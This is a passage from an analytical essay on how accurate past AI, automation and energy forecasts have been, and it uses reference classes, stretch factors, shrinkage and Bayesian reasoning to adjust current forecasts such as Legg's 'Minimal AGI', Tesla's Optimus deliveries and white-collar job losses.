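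In another experiment, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, and the date for occupations should not be later.

| Survey | Even-odds date for all tasks | Even-odds date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
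| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These gaps are much larger than the changes between surveys that attract attention, such as the 13-year shift from 2022 to 2023. Both versions asked people to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them, so slow adoption should not explain the difference. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of harder cases. Neither event has happened, so nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate date.

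The available answers also matter. Tetlock's forecasters had to use a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who believed a country had a 4% chance of getting nuclear weapons had to answer either zero or 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. This rounding makes little difference to a Brier score, but it makes the forecasts nearly useless for comparing small risks.

Specialists may forecast better if the question is about something they know. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they needed customising, then used past data to convert the answers into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Those costs were already known, so the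 test is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Automation forecasters might similarly ask engineers what still makes a robot fail, instead of when it will be on sale.

### Skill, difficulty and incentives

Comparisons of forecasters are most reliable when everyone answered the same questions. Comparisons of this kind give fair evidence that nuclear specialists knew more than other forecasters, that cost models were more accurate than energy specialists, and that AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. However, each result covers only a few events or one shared trend.

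Most other differences could come from the questions or from incentives. Companies and superforecasters erred in opposite directions, but companies were forecasting the sale of products that did not exist yet and superforecasters were forecasting test scores, so their errors do not show that one group is naturally more optimistic. Companies and famous futurists also gain attention by predicting early dates, and specialists who fear ridicule may prefer cautious ones. Caplan's perfect score and Kurzweil's poor one partly reflect how bold their claims were.

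| Forecaster | Usual direction of error | Strength of evidence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous futurists | too early | moderate; graders disagree and the samples are selective | forecasts of computing and communication |
| Famous AI pioneers | too early | weak to moderate; a few well-known statements | Russell and Norvig's chess forecast, made two years ahead |
| AI researchers in surveys | mixed in 2016; too late on language and mathematics since 2022 | moderate; many people but shared trends | robots and some games came later than forecast |
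| Superforecasters on AI | too late | moderate; a few related tests | they no longer expect slower progress than experts do |
| Companies on their own products | too early | strong for driving, weaker elsewhere | Waymo's plan to reach ten cities in 2026 |
| Specialists on energy costs | too late | moderate; six related technologies | hydrogen cost more than experts in the 2022 tournament forecast |
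| Models of energy costs | too late, usually by less | moderate; the same six technologies | one technology whose cost they did not overestimate |
| Specialists on nuclear weapons | probabilities slightly too high | weak; three countries | India, Pakistan and North Korea, which they rated well below certainty |

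## Adjusting a current AI forecast for past errors

Many people conclude from the failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s that present AI forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether past predictions gave him a reason to correct current ones. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced well-known predictions to their original texts.

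The argument for adjusting current AI forecasts needs three premises. Most past predictions of AI named dates that were too early, current predictions belong to the same reference class, and forecasts in one class tend to miss in the same direction. Together these imply that AI will probably arrive later than people now predict, but not that it is far away. With a stretch factor of 1.5, an event forecast to be two years away takes three years, so it comes only one year late.

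### Is the record as bad as it looks?

Muehlhauser agrees that early researchers were far too optimistic, especially between 1956 and 1973, when he thinks the hype peaked, but he also thinks people exaggerate the hype. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, a forecast Muehlhauser traces to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or face-to-face service, so it is unclear whether he meant general intelligence. There are also reasons besides Minsky's denial to doubt the 1970 *Life* article. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with its author said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald".

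Cautious researchers attracted less attention. In Michie's survey, 42% put human-level AI more than fifty years away and 27% put it within twenty. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would require computers to have some notion of meaning, which might take considerable time and innovation. This was a good AI forecast, but hardly anyone now cites it as one.

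Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the early 1980s, which may look like a second false alarm, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks. One of them was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Only three of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned collection were made between 1971 and 1992. Forty-six came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

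Some newer lists have the same problem by design. AI Forecast Ledger sets out to record "the loudest public predictions". AGIRecord marks a 2011 forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as having failed in 2018. According to TIME, Legg gave a 50% chance in 2011 that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. AGIRecord counts the forecast as a failure because he also gave some probability to dates around 2018. By that standard, almost any forecast with an honest range of dates would fail before its median date.

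### Which cases belong together

The economist Robin Hanson made a more careful version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought that, from the outside, the current boom looked no different from earlier ones. He added that if nobody knows how much research remains and progress comes in small steps, we have good reason to doubt that the goal is only five years away. This argument was strong in 2019, when the conversation took place. It is weaker now because AI has reached many intermediate goals, which are some evidence of how much research remains.

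The choice of reference class can reverse the direction of the correction. Famous predictions about thinking machines suggest that current forecast dates are too early, while most forecasts about mathematics and programming since 2022 suggest that they are too late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports mixed results, which suggests that a forecast about a robot and one about a chatbot may need opposite corrections even if the same person made both.

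Failures count for less when they share a cause. Agrawal and colleagues marked 23 company forecasts of self-driving cars as unrealised, but those companies all underestimated the same problem of unusual situations on the road. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With 23 forecasts and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.2. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 1.9. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but two dozen missed driving dates are probably worth one or two independent failures.

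Current forecasters may also have already corrected for past errors. In 1962, I. J. Good expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned colleagues about overselling the field and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. If a forecaster has already lengthened an estimate by half because of past failures, a reader who does the same makes it 2.25 times its original length. Forecasters can also know about a bias and still under-correct, as Cotra did in January 2026, so the best check on a correction is the forecaster's record since making it.

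Brooks would probably regard many of these objections as excuses. Replying to a reader who thought new technologies were spreading faster, he wrote that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different", except the wish to be special.

Brooks is right that a feeling of living at a turning point is no evidence of one, since people have that feeling either way. But a specific difference from earlier booms can be evidence. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked at what AI programs could do and criticised the methods researchers were using. Muehlhauser read his report fifty years later and found the criticisms largely correct. Someone who looks at AI programs today will find that they can write usable software and prove new theorems, which no earlier boom produced. Brooks's charge is more persuasive about wide use, where factories, customers and regulators still take time, than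 about what AI can do in a test.

### How much false alarms should count

Bayes' rule gives the effect of past false alarms on a new one. Suppose the question is whether human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and an "alarm" means that many prominent researchers say it will. Then

odds after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if AI is near ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

The numbers below are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AI is near, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks researchers would raise an alarm 90% of the time if it were near and 30% of the time if it were not. The 30% is a guess, which the forecaster holds as firmly as if they had observed ten decades in which AI was not near and researchers raised alarms in three. Because 90% is three times 30%, an alarm triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

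Human-level AI did not arrive in any of the six decades from 1956 to 2015. If researchers raised an alarm in two of them, as Muehlhauser's dates suggest, adding these decades brings the estimated false-alarm rate to (3 + 2) / (10 + 6), or 31%.

| Way of counting the history | Estimated false-alarm rate | Chance that AI is near, after a new alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 30% | 43% |
| Alarms in two of six decades | 31% | 42% |
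| Alarms in five of six decades | 50% | 31% |
| Fifty failed predictions as fifty separate alarms, ignoring quiet periods | 88% | 20% |

The last row shows how a long list of failed predictions can make an alarm look worthless. The row treats related predictions as independent and leaves out the years when researchers were quiet. Those years matter because an alarm that researchers seldom raise gives a lot of information, unlike a constant one, which gives none.

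Even in that row, the probability falls only to the 20% that the person started with. False alarms can make a warning uninformative, but a warning lowers the probability only if warnings are rarer when AI is near than when it is not. Someone who stops giving weight to AI researchers' warnings should return to the estimate that the other evidence supports. That estimate should account for the seventy years without human-level AI and the progress made during them.

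### Turning a record into a correction

Anyone correcting a forecast first needs to state whether it predicts a product launch or a first success in the laboratory, because a record of late launches is weak evidence of when a laboratory will first get a machine to work. The event also needs a definition that a grader could apply, and a forecast that something "could" happen needs a probability.

The next step is to choose at least two reference classes, preferably before calculating anything, so that the results do not influence the choice. One might contain earlier forecasts by the same person or company, and another might contain other people's forecasts about similar machines. The choice matters little if the classes give similar corrections, but if they do not, the final range should reflect the difference.

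The stretch factors must also include unresolved forecasts. Suppose a class has seven forecasts. Four came true, with factors of 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, and three have not yet come true, with factors so far of 1.2, 1.8 and 3.0. The median of the first four is 1.3, but this leaves out the three forecasts that are still late, including the one with the longest delay. Medical researchers often use the Kaplan–Meier method for a similar problem, when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Applied to forecasts, the method goes through the factors from lowest to highest. At each factor where a forecast came true, it calculates what share of the forecasts still under observation came true at that point.

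One of the seven forecasts came true at 0.8, and one of the remaining six at 1.1. Only four remained at 1.5, because the forecast still unresolved at 1.2 could not be followed any further, and one of those four came true. The estimated share still unresolved after 1.5 is therefore 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 54%. It falls to 27% at 2.0, so the median is 2.0 instead of 1.3. The method assumes that the unresolved forecasts will behave like the others. A promise that nobody will ever fulfil, such as Cruise's, should instead count towards a separate estimate of the chance that the event never happens.

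A factor from a few related cases is unreliable, so it should move towards 1, which means taking the forecast at face value. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One simple version raises the class's factor to a power:

adjusted factor = (class factor)^*w*, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + 3)

Here *n* is the number of independent cases. The constant 3 is a judgement that gives three independent cases the same weight as the starting assumption that the forecast has no bias. With a class factor of 3, one independent case gives an adjusted factor of 1.3, three give 1.7 and thirty give 2.7.

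The interval should also be wider, ideally by multiplying and dividing the expected wait by a larger factor rather than moving both ends out by the same number of years. Good gave his interval as a factor in 1959, when he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided it came within a century. His range was therefore 1972 to 1989. If the language models of 2023 count, the wait was 64 years, so he needed a factor of more than three.

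The last factor is the recent pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster estimated a year ago that an event was three years away. If it now seems two years away, the forecast is on schedule. If it still seems three years away, a year has passed with no visible progress towards it. This evidence is often better than an old reference class because it concerns the machine in question, but a forecaster who has already used it should not count it again.

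### Three forecasts from late 2026

The table applies the first steps to three current forecasts, before adjusting for recent pace. The class factors and numbers of independent cases are rough judgements based on the forecasting records for driving, robots, jobs and AI tests.

| Forecast | Reference class | Class factor | Independent cases | Adjusted factor | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
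| 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | AI company leaders' short-range statements | 2 | 3 | 1.41 | 52% |
| The same | researchers' forecasts on writing, programming and mathematics | 0.6 | 2 | 0.82 | 72% |
| Tesla delivers humanoid robots to other companies around the end of 2027 | Musk's dates for machines that still lacked a necessary ability | 2.5 | 2 | 1.44 | July 2028 |
| The same | production dates for vehicles that already worked | 1.8 | 3 | 1.34 | May 2028 |
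| Half of entry-level office jobs gone by May 2030 | Leontief and Duchin's scenario for clerical work | 2.5 | 1 | 1.26 | autumn 2031 |
| Automation pushes US unemployment to 10% by May 2030 | warnings of mass unemployment since 1964 | none, as it never happened | not applicable | not applicable | about 5% |

#### Legg's 65%

On 25 November 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). This is a capability forecast. Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

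AGI forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had already arrived. Legg disagreed and kept his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

A probability needs a slightly different correction from a date. If the chance per month is constant, stretching the wait by a factor *S* changes a probability *p* to

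1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*S*)

If one trusts the two classes' factors completely, a forecast of a 65% chance falls to 41% with the factor of 2 and rises to 83% with the factor of 0.6. Moving both factors towards 1 brings the results closer together, at 52% and 72%.

The lower figure uses a factor of 2, the middle of the range of 1 to 3 that Todd's estimate implies for company leaders. Their forecasts resemble Legg's, which also comes from a company leader and has a short horizon. The higher figure is based on milestones that AI reached early. This is a generous comparison for a test of general ability, because forecasts of single tasks don't account for the difficulty of having many skills ready by the same date. If Minimal AGI required 20 skills, and each independently had a 95% chance of being ready in time, the chance of having all 20 would be 36%.

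Legg's record is better than that of most people who predict AI. He told TIME that he first made his 2028 forecast more than two decades ago, so he has not pushed the date back. At the end of 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic sight, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed. Systems that roughly fit this description appeared between 2022 and 2024, a stretch factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This single case is consistent with the record of company leaders.

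Uncertainty about the factor changes the probability less than the choice of class does. If factors of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8 are equally likely, the average probability is 54%. The fast progress of 2026 might justify a higher number, but Legg presumably accounted for it when he raised his estimate from 50%. A probability of 50% to 60% that such a system will exist is therefore reasonable. The chance that anyone will have confirmed it by then is lower, because Legg's proposed test gives teams months to search for weaknesses. For example, a system finished in December 2027 could not pass before 2028.

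#### Tesla's Optimus

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on 21 October Musk expected to deliver Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, to outside companies around the end of 2027. This is a deployment forecast with a horizon of about 14 months. Musk also expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, but *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that he gave no number of robots, so the delivery forecast is easier to grade.

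Musk and Tesla had given earlier dates for the same robot. In April 2024 Musk said that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025, according to Morris (2024). Measured to the end of 2025, that forecast already has a stretch factor of at least 1.5. In July 2024 he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. Early in 2025 Tesla planned to build 10,000 robots that year, or at least several thousand, but CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025) cites a report that Tesla dropped the plan in the summer. If Tesla has still not built 10,000, the factor for that forecast is about 2 and rising.

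Musk's January 2016 forecast of a driverless trip across the country within two years belongs in the same class, because the car, like the robot, lacked an ability it needed. Even if Tesla's first taxi rides without a safety monitor count as success, the factor is 5. Because only one of the four forecasts counts as fulfilled, the median factor could be anywhere from about 1.75 to 5, so the table's 2.5 is a moderate choice. The four forecasts count as two cases because Musk made all of them and three concern the same robot.

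Tesla's record is better for vehicles that already worked before production began. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate in the summer of 2018. The stretch factor is between 1.5 and a little over 2, depending on when in 2017 the count starts. Pony.ai's production date gives a similar factor, and Honda's gives about 1.1.

Without shrinkage, the two classes' factors give December 2028 and October 2029, a gap of ten months. Shrinkage reduces the gap to less than two months, but the recent pace suggests that the resulting dates are too early. In July 2024 Musk's date was at most 29 months away, and 27 months later it was still 14 months away. At that rate, the last 14 months will take about 26. The pace since April 2024 is slower and would imply almost six years.

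A reasonable central estimate is therefore autumn 2028. Halving and doubling the wait gives a range of late 2027 to late 2030. Tesla could also cancel the robot, or meet the date by delivering a few units that do little work, which wouldn't show that the robot is useful.

The choice of reference class matters much more for Tesla's larger goal. Tesla has installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, and Musk said that reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, would take at least a year. The Model 3 suggests that Tesla will get there late, while the retail plans suggest that it may never get there, since Kroger opened eight of 20 planned robotic warehouses and Amazon opened only about 1% of the Go shops it was considering.

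The details of Optimus fit the retail plans better. Musk told investors that Optimus's hands, durability and AI all still need work. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts, so the scarcest one limits output, and that Tesla has disclosed neither output nor orders.

One of those parts is a compact gear for the joints. A million robots would need 14 million of them, about six times current world production, according to 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*. If Tesla bought every such gear in the world, it could build about 170,000 robots a year. Suppliers can expand, but they have to build the factories first.

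#### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. VandeHei and Allen (2025) reported this in the Axios article *Behind the Curtain: A white-collar bloodbath*. It is an impact forecast that runs to May 2030. Because Amodei said "could", no outcome would strictly prove him wrong. He also combined two events that could happen separately, since young people who cannot find office work may take other jobs or stay in education.

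The closest past case to a forecast of office job losses is Leontief and Duchin's scenario for clerical work. The actual decline took about two and a half times as long as they had allowed. A single case deserves little weight, so after shrinkage the forecast date moves only from May 2030 to the autumn of 2031. With full weight on this case, it would move to late 2037.

A reference class has to match the kind of forecaster as well as the subject, so Bureau of Labor Statistics projections would be a misleading class for Amodei's forecast. The bureau projected that customer service jobs would fall by 5.5% over ten years, and they fell by almost that much in one. Applying the resulting stretch factor of 0.1 to Amodei's five years would mean that half the jobs were gone by the end of 2025. But the bureau's projections are cautious by design and Amodei's statement was a warning, so the bureau's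 error can't be used to estimate the error in his forecast.

Recent data give a better idea of the pace. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 19% employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs. If that gap opened at a constant percentage rate from late 2022 to the summer of 2026 and kept widening at that rate, it would reach 50% in about 2035. To reach 50% by May 2030, it would have to widen more than twice as fast from then on, which is possible if AI keeps improving quickly. But the gap compares two groups of workers rather than counting jobs lost, and other causes may explain part of it.

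Mass unemployment needs a different calculation because forecasts of it have not yet come true, so we can't calculate a stretch factor. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). The *Triple Revolution* memorandum appeared 62 years ago, and 3.4 years remain until May 2030, so the rule gives about a 5% chance of mass unemployment by then.

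American unemployment has reached 10% three times since 1964, in 1982 and 2009 because of recessions and in 2020 because of a pandemic. At a rate of three episodes in 62 years, the chance of another by May 2030 from any cause is about 15%. A recession could therefore make the forecast look right even if AI contributed little to the rise in unemployment.

The 5% estimate assumes that AI will affect workers as earlier machines did, so it depends on whether Legg's forecast is right. Suppose Minimal AGI has a 55% chance of arriving before 2028, and the chance of 10% unemployment from automation by May 2030 is 20% if it does and 3% if it does not. The total chance is then 0.55 × 20% + 0.45 × 3%, or about 12%. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show that someone who accepts Legg's estimate cannot rely entirely on the history of ordinary automation. Hanson observed that people give different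 dates when asked about lost jobs instead of human-level AI.

### Why a slower pace does not stretch every date equally

The stretch factor applies the same proportional slowdown to all future developments. This is a useful approximation for a short forecast about one machine, but it can be badly wrong over several years, as *AI 2027* illustrates.

If progress continued at its 2025 pace, 65% of the scenario's, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo's model puts it about a year later because it allows for slower growth in computing power and the research workforce.

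Suppose an event needs 24 months of progress at the forecast pace. At 65% of that pace, it takes 37 months. If the pace then drops to 40% after two years because companies cannot buy computers as quickly, it takes 45 months. If AI instead begins to speed up research after two years and brings the pace back to 100%, it takes 32 months. Measurements of the pace in the first year would be the same in all three cases.

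Some stages do not slow down when research does. If a robot needs 12 months of research followed by 12 months to build a factory, and research runs at 60% of the expected pace, the total is 32 months. Slowing both stages to 60% would give 40. If the company builds the factory during the research, the robot is ready in 20 months instead of the 12 expected at full pace, provided late design changes do not force the company to rebuild the production line. Tesla faces this risk because it is installing a production line while parts of Optimus are still changing.

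A deliberate pause adds a fixed delay. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a six-month halt would add about six months to a forecast date in either 2028 or 2032. A stretch factor calculated from the 2028 date would make the 2032 date far too late. It is therefore better to identify the cause of a past delay before applying it to a new forecast, and to stretch only the stages that the same cause can affect.
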